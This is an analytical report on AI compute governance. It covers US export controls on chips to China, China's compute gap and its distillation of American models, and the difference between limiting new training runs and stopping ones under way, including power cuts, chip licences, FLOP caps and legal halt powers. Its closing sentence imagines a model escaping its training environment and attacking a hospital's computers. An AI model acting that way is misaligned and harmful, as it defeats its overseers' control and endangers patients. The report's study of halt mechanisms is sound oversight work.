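| October 2023 | Performance density replaces link speed; more equipment and more countries need licences |
| December 2024 | Ban on sales of high-bandwidth memory |
| 2025 | Washington stops H20 sales, then allows them again in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 replace a presumption of denial |
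| November 2026 | New rule requires licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies |

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the same top speed as an H100 and more memory. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing and a 25 percent tariff. By May, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Washington had cleared ten companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each.

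A stock of 75,000 H200s was enough for a very large training run. At 40 percent of their top speed, the chips would match Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in about 193 days, a sensible length for a run. But the Chinese government discouraged purchases and withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies got about 10,000 chips each, and the same run would take four years with that many. About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong in November, with nearly as much computing power as xAI had at the end of 2025. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, without giving a reason. By then, the Chinese government was doing more than the US government to keep H200s out of Chinese data centres.

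It was less clear whether Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad. The 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but it did not specify whether renting out a chip's computing power counted, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia installed large numbers of American chips and served Chinese customers.

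On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply covered chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP, at one site or across linked sites. It exempts recommendation systems. It also requires licences for covered chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

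*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed for 8.6 months, those chips would perform about 7×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's 10^25 threshold and about a seventieth of Grok 4's training compute. A Chinese company could still rent below the limit at several unconnected sites, but it would have trouble using them together for one training run.

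The rule's legal footing is uncertain. BIS maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. But according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and it had backed a bill to extend its authority. A court might conclude that BIS needed that bill to restrict the rentals.

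### The gap in computing power

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, reports this estimate. The gap in production is wider, with 80,000 Hours putting American output of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. That figure presumably includes the chips that TSMC makes for American designers.

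Export controls caused only part of this gap. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the compute shortage at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as controls. 80,000 Hours notes that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Chinese companies buy less compute than American companies both because sanctions raise the price and because they spend less. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and it cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. Together, these figures imply a 6.4-fold gap in the compute bought. At equal prices the gap would still be fourfold, so by this rough calculation lower spending accounts for most of it. This probably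 understates the effect of the controls, because some Chinese companies would have spent more if they had been allowed to buy the best chips.

Domestic supply has not filled the gap. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that Chinese chips have improved in both computing power and data transfer but still face major bottlenecks. Memory is the clearest bottleneck, since only about 16 percent of the AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, is making in 2026 use Chinese memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

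Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, published by a venture capital firm, estimates that Chinese factories could make more processors in 2026 than Chinese-made memory can support, which is only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips or similar ones. The estimate needs confirmation because it comes from an investor, but it is consistent with the worldwide memory shortage. A 910C is slower than an H100, so even 300,000 of them would have less than half the computing power xAI had at the end of 2025.

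China still depends on American chips, even though the United States is trying to limit its supply. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power at the end of 2027.

### Delays and changes of hardware

The shortage first became obvious when companies tried to serve users. In July 2025 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which did very well on coding and science tests, and within days the company apologised for how slowly the model ran. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had startled investors that January, reportedly delayed its next model to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*.

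Because a final run takes only a small share of a developer's compute, a company short of chips can prioritize that run and make customers wait. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more easily than a single training run. A good Chinese model is therefore weak evidence that the controls failed. Their effects may appear as slower service, fewer experiments and fewer models.

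Evidence of delays to new models is thinner. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a November 2026 Reuters report that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had delayed releases because it had lost access to advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* quotes Tencent's president, Martin Lau, as saying the new rule on renting "sets everyone back in China". Neither account shows how long any particular run was delayed, and a company behind schedule for other reasons might blame US export controls.

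DeepSeek is trying to stop using American hardware altogether. It is adopting Huawei's Ascend chips, which means moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA platform to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Rewriting the code takes engineers away from improving models, even if the new chips work well, but the switch would make DeepSeek less vulnerable to the next American export rule.

### How far behind Chinese models are

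Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its capabilities index, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese models with freely available weights were four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

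These estimates compare release dates, so they miss the months that American companies often keep their best models internal. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this. The lag may also have begun to grow again. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of nine months if American laboratories succeed in limiting distillation. It also reports that in November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for the best American one, though some of that difference comes from new tests that Artificial Analysis had recently introduced when it changed its methods.

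A lag of seven months looks small for a 16-fold difference in compute, and IFP has tried to explain why. IFP uses the past relationship between compute and capabilities to estimate that the American advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a lead close to the one Epoch measures.

Sixteen is four doublings, so the first step implies that each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months:

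lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute advantage)

By the same formula, 6.5 months is two doublings, so distillation helps a Chinese laboratory as much as quadrupling its chips would. A doubling time of 3.25 months is plausible. If the compute of frontier runs grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, the combined gain is 15-fold a year, or a doubling about every 3.1 months. At that pace, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute and equally good methods would be just over 12 months behind.

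The estimate assumes that labs on both sides put similar shares of their compute into final runs and use it equally well, and that the historical relationship between compute and capability still holds. The distillation figure depends partly on experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and such evidence is scarce.

The result is also sensitive to the compute ratio of 16. AI Futures Project uses a fivefold American advantage, though it compares whole countries, which is less relevant to frontier runs than comparing leading laboratories. With that ratio, the formula gives a lead of about 7.5 months, almost exactly the lag Epoch measures, leaving no difference to attribute to distillation. The close match between 13 minus 6.5 and the measured lag is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because smuggled chips, stolen research or better efficiency could account for the same difference.

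ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers probably gain more than 6.5 months by following American ones. They can also wait for specialised datasets and training tasks to become cheap, and copy methods that others have already paid to test.

### What Chinese laboratories gain from distillation

Anthropic has published most of the evidence on the scale of distillation. In February 2026, it reported that three Chinese laboratories generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to LawAI, a research institute. In September, it reported that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

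Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Congress to act against them, which is reason for some caution about its account. But other evidence shows that distillation is common. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from research into industry. The article also notes that distillation is legal and widespread elsewhere, and that Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique.

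The number of messages indicates how much effort went into distillation, but not how much it helped. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 percent to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples. The examples came from DeepSeek's own strongest model, so the experiment shows that distillation can help a small model but doesn't measure how much a frontier model gains from distilling American ones.

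*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that classic distillation requires information from inside a model that paying customers can't see, so they can only train on its answers. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that a stronger model's answers don't always improve a weaker one, and that distillation at scale still takes a lot of compute.

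Some Chinese developers also have doubts about distillation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese outlet reported his view that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it hard to move ahead. Another report attributed the ban to fear of the White House.

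Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test of how much distillation matters. The company says they have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If IFP is right and the defences last, the Chinese lag should grow from about seven months towards 13, but it should barely change if distillation matters as little as the sceptics think. The rule on renting arrived at about the same time, so either the rule or the defences could explain a longer lag.

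### Delay or stimulus

Anthropic calls the export controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a two-year lead, for example, would let American developers spend six months making their models safe. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls cost his company its Chinese market and that selling there would keep Chinese developers on American technology. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome.

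The first argument that the controls backfired concerns chips. Chinese companies have worked harder on their own chips since 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, and some American officials hoped that H200 sales would slow this work. Beijing's reluctance to let the H200 in suggests it also thinks scarcity helps its chip industry, though it reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the H200 too.

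The second part of the case is that Chinese laboratories have become more efficient. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Moonshot has trained a reasoning model to work in 4-bit arithmetic, which makes it cheaper to run. DeepSeek has found ways to do more with fewer chips. Amodei replies that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly on the existing trend, in which the cost of a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. It is also not obvious why a shortage of chips would make researchers more inventive overall, since they need chips to test ideas. American laboratories can adopt whatever the Chinese publish.

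Both sides could be right, because the controls could hold developers back for five years while helping to build an industry that supplies them afterwards. Measuring the stimulus requires an estimate of how fast Chinese chip production would have grown without the controls. China already had strong reasons to build its own industry after losing access to the best lithography machines in 2019, so growth since 2022 isn't enough to show that the controls stimulated it. The evidence would be stronger if orders and investment rose above trend after each tightening and fell after each loosening. That test has become harder to apply since China began turning away chips that the US allows.

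To measure efficiency, researchers could compare how much compute Chinese and American developers need to reach the same score at the same date, but few developers publish that figure. To measure delay, they could compare Chinese companies that lose their rented clusters under the new rule with those that already train on domestic chips. If only the first group releases its next models late, the lost access is the likely cause.

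Stockpiles, smuggling and foreign cloud services make these comparisons harder. Stockpiles postpone the effect of a ban, so a study done too soon will find little effect. Nobody knows the full amount of smuggling, though Mint put the value of banned chips that entered China in just a few months of 2025 at $1 billion. A recent study found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Renting chips abroad was the largest channel, and US authorities did little to stop it before November 2026.

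For most of this period, Chinese developers could still get chips, but at higher prices and less reliably. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what a well-enforced entry limit would do. It does show how hard enforcement is, since the United States took four years to address the largest gap in its controls, even with the cooperation of the only company that makes the essential chipmaking machines.

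### Runs already under way

The controls made training runs smaller, later or more expensive for some Chinese developers, but there is no public record of the controls halting a run. A ban on new shipments doesn't affect a cluster already running, so a company that lost its supplier could finish its current run before it needed a new supplier.

The 2026 rule comes closer to interrupting a run because it also applies to chips already installed abroad. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the limit when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days of its effective date to continue. BIS planned to publish it on 19 November, which would put the deadline in mid-February 2027. A 90-day run that began on the day of publication could just finish in time. A longer run might lose its chips partway through, and its developer would have to find another cluster to continue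 from the last checkpoint.

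## How limiting new runs differs from stopping a current one

An entry limit and a stop order can have the same aim, such as preventing a dangerous model, and people often use the same words for both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that is mainly an entry limit, because it is meant to prevent runs above an agreed threshold by controlling chips, clusters and supply chains. The distinction matters because the two kinds of control affect different developers.

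### One developer with a million chips

Suppose a developer has 1 million AI chips, and a frontier run takes 200,000 of them for 90 days. Each run uses 18 million chip-days. The developer's chips supply 365 million chip-days a year, enough for about 20 runs, five at a time.

No developer would use its chips this way, because developers also need compute to serve customers and run experiments. A developer that divided its compute roughly as OpenAI did, with half going to inference and a tenth of the rest to final runs, would complete one such run a year. It could move some compute from other work to training if it had to.

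If all AI chip production ended today, the current run would finish as planned, and the developer would still have enough chips for 20 runs a year. A newcomer with no chips couldn't start a run unless an existing owner sold or rented chips to it.

If a government stopped the current run instead, the other 800,000 chips would stay usable, and the newcomer could still buy chips. The developer could restart the run on a different 200,000 chips if the order applied only to one cluster. To prevent that, the order would have to cover the model or the training plan.

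A ban on chip production becomes more restrictive over time because existing chips fail. If 10 percent of the working chips fail each year, 59 percent are left after five years.

| Years after production ends | Chips still working | 90-day runs possible per year | Time for one frontier run on all the chips, if runs keep growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 18 days |
| 1 | 900,000 | 18 | 100 days |
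| 2 | 810,000 | 16 | 18 months |
| 3 | 729,000 | 15 | 8.5 years |
| 5 | 590,000 | 12 | about 260 years |

Chip failures alone would take a long time to stop this developer. After five years, it could still fill two clusters of 200,000 chips each, and the 190,000 left over could complete the same run in 95 days.

The need for larger runs would affect the developer much sooner. After about 19 months, a run that kept up with the fivefold trend would occupy all the developer's working chips for more than 8.6 months, which Epoch AI estimates is the best run length. Data centre growth suggests a similar date. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the cluster for a frontier run grew at that rate from 200,000 chips, it would need all the developer's remaining chips after about 15 months.

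But if production ended everywhere, no rival could keep up with the old trend either. The developer would advance more slowly than before but would still be far ahead of any newcomer.

### Five points of comparison

| | Limit on new chips or new runs | Stop order |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it reaches | Anyone who lacks the chips or permission to begin | A developer with a run under way |
| How soon it acts | At once for a newcomer; a chip limit may take a year or more to affect a developer with a large stock | As soon as the developer complies |
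| What the developer has already spent | The cost of preparation, and sometimes of idle chips | The same, plus the compute used so far |
| What a regulator must know | Who makes and buys chips, or how large a planned run is | That a run is under way, where it is and who controls it |
| What stays possible afterwards | Under a chip limit, any run on existing chips | Other runs, new purchases and, if the checkpoint survives, resuming the run |

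A limit on new chips protects whoever already has chips from competitors, while a stop order holds back a developer that has already overcome every barrier to entry. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Their paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

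A stop order on day 60 of the example run would prevent the last 30 days of training. A ban on chip production that day would have no effect on the run, and the developer's stock of chips might keep growing for months as earlier orders arrived. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were working if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. A production ban then would not have stopped the other 4 to 8 million from coming into use. A government that wanted faster results would have to restrict deliveries or installation.

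Stopping a run also wastes more money than refusing to let it begin, unless the developer can resume later. At the earlier prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the example run costs between $650 million and $1.3 billion, and the developer has spent two-thirds of that by day 60. If the developer keeps its last checkpoint, it loses only time and the cost of idle chips, at most $7 million to $14 million a day. If the government makes it delete the checkpoint, it loses everything it has spent on the run.

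On day 60, the developer also needs only another $216 million to $432 million of computing to finish the model, so it has more reason to resist a stop order than it would have had to resist a refusal on the first day, when the whole cost was still ahead.

A regulator can more easily get the information it needs about new chips than about existing ones. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers it much easier to track production in a few factories than to find chips already distributed. Chips at large sites are an exception. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to detect. By that standard, a cluster of 200,000 chips would be easy to find.

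It can be hard to tell what the chips are doing. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield explain in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024) that a data centre operator can see how many chips a customer uses, when it uses them and how much internet traffic reaches them. Clusters that serve customers have constant traffic, while training clusters typically read data stored on site. Reinforcement learning could make traffic a less reliable signal, since a model that practises tasks on the web also produces it.

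A regulator can more easily confirm that chips are idle than work out what running chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips without power can't be training, and that inspectors could probably check this if they knew a site's power draw and what backup generators it had. But cutting power to a whole site to stop one run would also interrupt every other user there.

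A developer that stops a training run on day 60 still has an unfinished model, which may already be useful, whereas one that never starts the run has no new model. Barnett points out that ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves numerous checkpoints, and that nobody has solved how to verify their deletion. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A stop order may therefore come too late if the government is concerned about what the model can already do.

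### Whether a limit on new chips slows the leader

The example suggests a general argument that a limit on new chips does not slow the leading developer soon. It has three premises:

1. The leader's current run uses chips that are already installed.
2. New chips take months to arrive, so the leader loses nothing until then.
3. The leader can move chips from inference to training if it needs more.

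One objection to relying on installed chips is that they fail. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, about 5,100 of the 200,000 chips would fail during the 90-day run. A developer with 800,000 other chips could easily replace the failed ones, so this is a bigger problem for a newcomer with exactly 200,000.

A stronger objection is that the leader may not own its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and if production ended, the owners could raise the price or take the chips back when the contracts allowed it. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that Musk said he asked for a short contract when SpaceX rented chips to Anthropic because "we might need the compute back". Installed chips therefore protect a developer less if it rents them.

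The waiting time for new chips protects the leader less than assumed in the argument. The leader regularly receives chips it ordered months earlier and plans its growth around them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If the example developer were growing that fast and a production ban took three months to affect deliveries, it would stop at 1.4 million chips instead of reaching 2 million after six months and 4 million after a year, even if none failed.

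New chips will soon far outnumber existing ones. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI finds quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips are still worth controlling because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The example supports them, because a million chips are enough for 20 runs a year whether they make up a third of the world's stock or a ninth.

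There is good evidence that the same chips can do both inference and training. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, SpaceX moved its training from the Colossus 1 data centre to Colossus 2, and Anthropic planned to use the capacity it rented mainly to serve Claude subscribers. Those chips went from training to inference, but the hardware also allows the reverse.

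Moving chips from inference back to training reduces the revenue that pays for much of the training. The chips may also be spread across many sites, which makes them harder to use for a single run. Some of the chips that run a developer's models are outside its control. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models may use about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI has in total, and OpenAI can't reassign those chips.

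The argument is therefore right about the leader's next run and probably the one after that, but wrong about the leader's plans for the following year. Whether it holds also depends on when the limit begins. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If each chip in the example were an H100, the run would have occupied all of the 2023 total for 180 days, but only about an eighth of the 2025 total for 90 days.

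In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say that timing matters to their plan for a worldwide moratorium on AI chip production. They argue that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and cite forecasts that AI computing power will grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They think controls on existing chips and on research into better algorithms would help, but might not be needed to delay dangerous AI by decades.

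It seems too optimistic to expect a ban on chip production alone to remain effective for decades. If methods keep improving threefold a year, as Epoch estimates, existing chips would be about 59,000 times as effective after ten years. Progress would probably slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments, but it would have to slow enormously for the ban to work that long.

### Exemptions for existing holders and runs

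A new limit can exempt chips that people already own, models they have already trained, or runs they have already begun. Each exemption gives existing developers a different advantage.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let owners keep their existing chips but limit how they could use them. Large data centres could stay where they are, but within 120 days every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so a developer with a million chips could still serve customers with its existing models but could not begin another frontier run.

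The treaty would let people keep using existing models trained above the new compute cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were 50 to 100 such models in mid-2025. They say a ban on using them would be unworkable because many developers have published their models' weights. Grok 4 was trained with about 500 times as much compute as the cap allows, so a newcomer would have great difficulty matching it. The treaty would slightly reduce the advantage of older models by limiting their further training to 10^23 FLOP.

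Exempting runs already under way would encourage developers to start runs early. If a government announced the exemption in advance, the example developer could use all its chips to begin five runs on the last day before the limit took effect, while a newcomer waiting for its first delivery of chips could begin none. The government could reduce this rush by exempting only runs that were under way on the day of the announcement, up to the amount of compute the developer had already planned.

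The transition period in the EU's AI Act depends on when a model was released, EUbusiness reports. A model still in training on 2 August 2025 did not qualify for it, however early its run had begun. Developers therefore had no reason to rush into a new run, though they had a reason to release an almost finished model sooner.

### Hard cases

Some controls are hard to classify because they affect both new and current runs, or because it is unclear when a run began. Asking whether training has started and who decided to halt it helps to classify them.

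A cap that takes effect during a training run, with no exemption for that run, would stop it as well as limit later ones. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, any training of a model created before the treaty would count as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP. If the example's 200,000 chips each achieved 8×10^14 FLOP/s, as in the earlier calculation, they would reach that limit in about ten minutes. If officials decided that a half-trained model did not yet count as a model, the 10^24 limit would apply, and the run would have passed it less than two hours after it began. A duty threshold that took effect on the same day would add paperwork but let the run continue.

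**Reinforcement learning on an existing model.** A developer may return to a finished model a year later and train it further with reinforcement learning. Under the EU's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Orrick explains that any later training by the original developer is part of the same lifecycle and never creates a new model. If a government applied that approach to a ban on new runs, the developer could argue that the later training was part of the old run.

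A better test is whether the developer planned the reinforcement learning as part of the original run. If so, an order to halt before that stage stops a current run. If the developer decided on the extra training after finishing the model, that training is a new run, and an entry limit should cover it. A limit on chip production would not soon affect either case, because the developer could use chips it already had.

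Good records would make this test easier to apply. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on language models trained in several stages, uses the EU's formula to calculate compute for each stage. It includes the 32 Nvidia B200 chips that graded the model's answers throughout each reinforcement learning stage. It also calculates compute separately for Snowdon, an earlier stage on which the larger Thomson model was based, so a regulator would still have to decide whether the two belonged to one run.

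A cloud lease that expires on a known date works as an entry limit, because the developer can take the date into account before starting a training run. If the cloud company ends the lease early, it can interrupt a run that the developer expected to finish. Early termination is a stop order if a government told the company to cut off the developer, but not if the company acted for its own reasons.

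Anthropic's contract with SpaceX shows how uncertain a lease can be. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the contract runs until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the value of the full term. Musk, quoted by Stocktwits, described the contract as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel afterwards with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX gave notice on the first day of an 8.6-month run, the developer would lose the chips about a third of the way through.

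When a developer postpones a planned run, there is no run to stop and no checkpoint to keep, though the press may call it a pause. A delay required by a government would be an entry limit. The small runs that developers use to test their plans complicate this, since each is also a training run. Ordering a developer to end those tests would be a stop order, although the developer would lose far less than if it had to abandon the final run.

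When a developer must renew its permit at each stage of a training run, the first permit is an entry limit, and a refusal to renew it halts a run already under way. If officials do nothing, the run must stop, whereas a run that needs no further approval can continue unless officials order it to stop.

Heim and colleagues describe a possible "start switch", which several parties would control jointly through cryptography so that no single developer could begin a risky run alone. If those parties had to approve the run again at each checkpoint, they could also stop it by refusing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors before a run above 10^22 FLOP begins. During the run, the treaty's technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities.

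Renewals give officials regular chances to examine a model, but they can be expensive. If the example run had three stages and each of its two renewals took ten days, the 200,000 chips would be idle for 20 days, costing $144 million to $288 million. As with approval before a run, a newcomer with no other work for its chips would bear most of that cost.

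## What it takes to stop a run in progress

Large training runs often stop and restart, usually because hardware fails. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), one of the most detailed public records, reports that Meta's run for its largest Llama 3 model stopped 466 times in 54 days of pretraining on about 16,000 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, for maintenance or to change settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled all but three of the restarts without significant manual work, and the cluster still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

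A developer that can recover from eight or nine stops a day can easily pause a run on purpose, but stopping it is much harder for anyone else, technically and legally.

### Saving and resuming

Meta's run had an unexpected stop about every three hours. If the 100,000 chips in the earlier example failed at the same rate, the run would have one about every half hour. The developer therefore has to save checkpoints often, but each save delays training a little. If a save holds up the run for d minutes, the developer saves every T minutes, and failures come M minutes apart on average, the share of time lost is roughly

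d/T + T/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work lost to failures, which come on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the interval between saves is T = √(2dM). If each save takes 0.1 minutes (d) and failures come 30 minutes apart on average (M), the best interval is about two and a half minutes, and the run loses about 8 percent of its time, not counting restarts.

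Even if someone cut the power without warning, this developer would lose only a minute or so of training, worth a few thousand dollars at the earlier prices. With a little notice, it could save a checkpoint first and lose no training.

The weights in a checkpoint are enough to run the model, so a halted run leaves a working model that the developer can use and a thief can steal. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes in 16-bit form, which fits on one ordinary drive. A stop order has to specify separately what happens to the saved weights.

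Stopping reinforcement learning can be messier, because the model may be using software tools or the internet when the run is stopped. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that stopping a deployed AI agent doesn't undo the messages it has sent or the records it has changed, and that instructions it has already issued may still take effect. The same applies to a model in training if its practice tasks reach real systems. But reinforcement learning uses many separate kinds of task, called environments, so a developer can suspend the risky ones and continue training on the rest.

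### What a pause costs the developer

Leaving the chips in the example idle for two weeks would cost the developer $50 million to $100 million, though a company with other work for them would lose much less.

Lost time is harder to recover. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, it grows by about 6 percent in two weeks and 20 percent in six. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on Epoch AI's index, and six weeks is about a fifth of that gap.

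A long pause also makes the checkpoint less valuable, because a new run could use better methods. Suppose methods improve by a factor of g during the pause and only a new run can use them. If the developer had finished a fraction f of the old run, resuming it takes 1 − f of the original compute, while reaching the same level from scratch takes 1/g. Resuming is cheaper only if

1 − f < 1/g

A run stopped on day 60 of 90 has a third of its compute left to use. If methods improve threefold a year, resuming it would take less compute than starting again until the pause had lasted a year. A run stopped on day 30 has two-thirds left, so starting again would take less compute after about four and a half months. In practice, the developer could apply some new methods to the old checkpoint, especially in post-training, which would keep it useful for longer. Methods would probably also improve more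 slowly if the pause covered the whole industry.

### How someone else could stop a run

Cutting the electricity supply is the most obvious way for an outsider to stop a run, because a utility or data centre operator can already disconnect a site without new technology. However, a site with its own generators could keep running, and the developer could resume the run from a checkpoint at another data centre. Perez adds that a sudden cut may destroy the logs investigators need to work out what happened. Cutting power is also a crude emergency measure, since it cuts off the site's other users.

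A cloud company can already stop a single customer's run by cutting off the customer's access to the chips. This could work against OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute. It would be less useful against Google, which would have to shut off its own run.

Chip licences would let a regulator stop particular chips without the data centre's help. Each chip would need its licence renewed periodically and would stop working when it expired, so officials could stop a run by not renewing the licences. With an "offline" licence, the chip wouldn't need a permanent connection to the regulator. Perez cites two versions of the idea. A 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security proposed a security module that ties each chip to a periodically renewed key. A 2025 proposal would use firmware that needs occasional approval from the manufacturer or a regulator.

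The length of the licence determines how quickly it can stop a run. If chips renewed their licences weekly, the example run could continue for up to seven days after officials decided to stop it, performing up to 4.8×10^25 FLOP in that time. Daily renewal would reduce this to about 7×10^24 but give the system more chances to fail. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, ten of the 100,000 chips would drop out each day, and each failure could hold up the whole cluster until a spare took over. The keys would also be an attractive target, since whoever stole them might be able to switch off a large part of the world's AI computing.

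Limits built into chips could stop a run without anyone having to decide to stop it at the time. A chip with a FLOP cap would count its operations and stop at a fixed total. If each of the 100,000 chips had an allowance of 10^21 FLOP, the example run would halt after 14.5 days, at 10^26 FLOP. But a simple counter couldn't distinguish one large run from thousands of small ones. A developer with 600,000 such chips could also complete the full run of about 6×10^26 FLOP, using roughly the whole allowance of each chip.

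*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes FLOP caps alongside other controls, including "fixed sets", which would restrict which chips can work together. Fixed sets would limit the size of the cluster a developer could assemble, so they would take effect mainly before a run begins.

These hardware controls are much less ready than a power switch. According to the paper, published in September 2025, not all its mechanisms were ready to deploy, particularly those that require hardware changes. Manufacturers would also have to build the controls into new chips, and developers could keep using the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

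### Who may order a halt

Perez examined forty laws, technical standards, company policies and other instruments that govern AI, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. His definition covered any power for officials to order a halt, duty on a private party to carry one out, or requirement to build in the ability to stop. Three of the seven, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. He found that none of the seven specifically targets training.

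The Korean law might still reach some training runs. The head of any central government agency can require a developer to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the developer must comply unless it has good cause not to. A worrying test score is unlikely to meet that standard, but it might apply if a model escaped its training environment and began attacking a hospital's computers.

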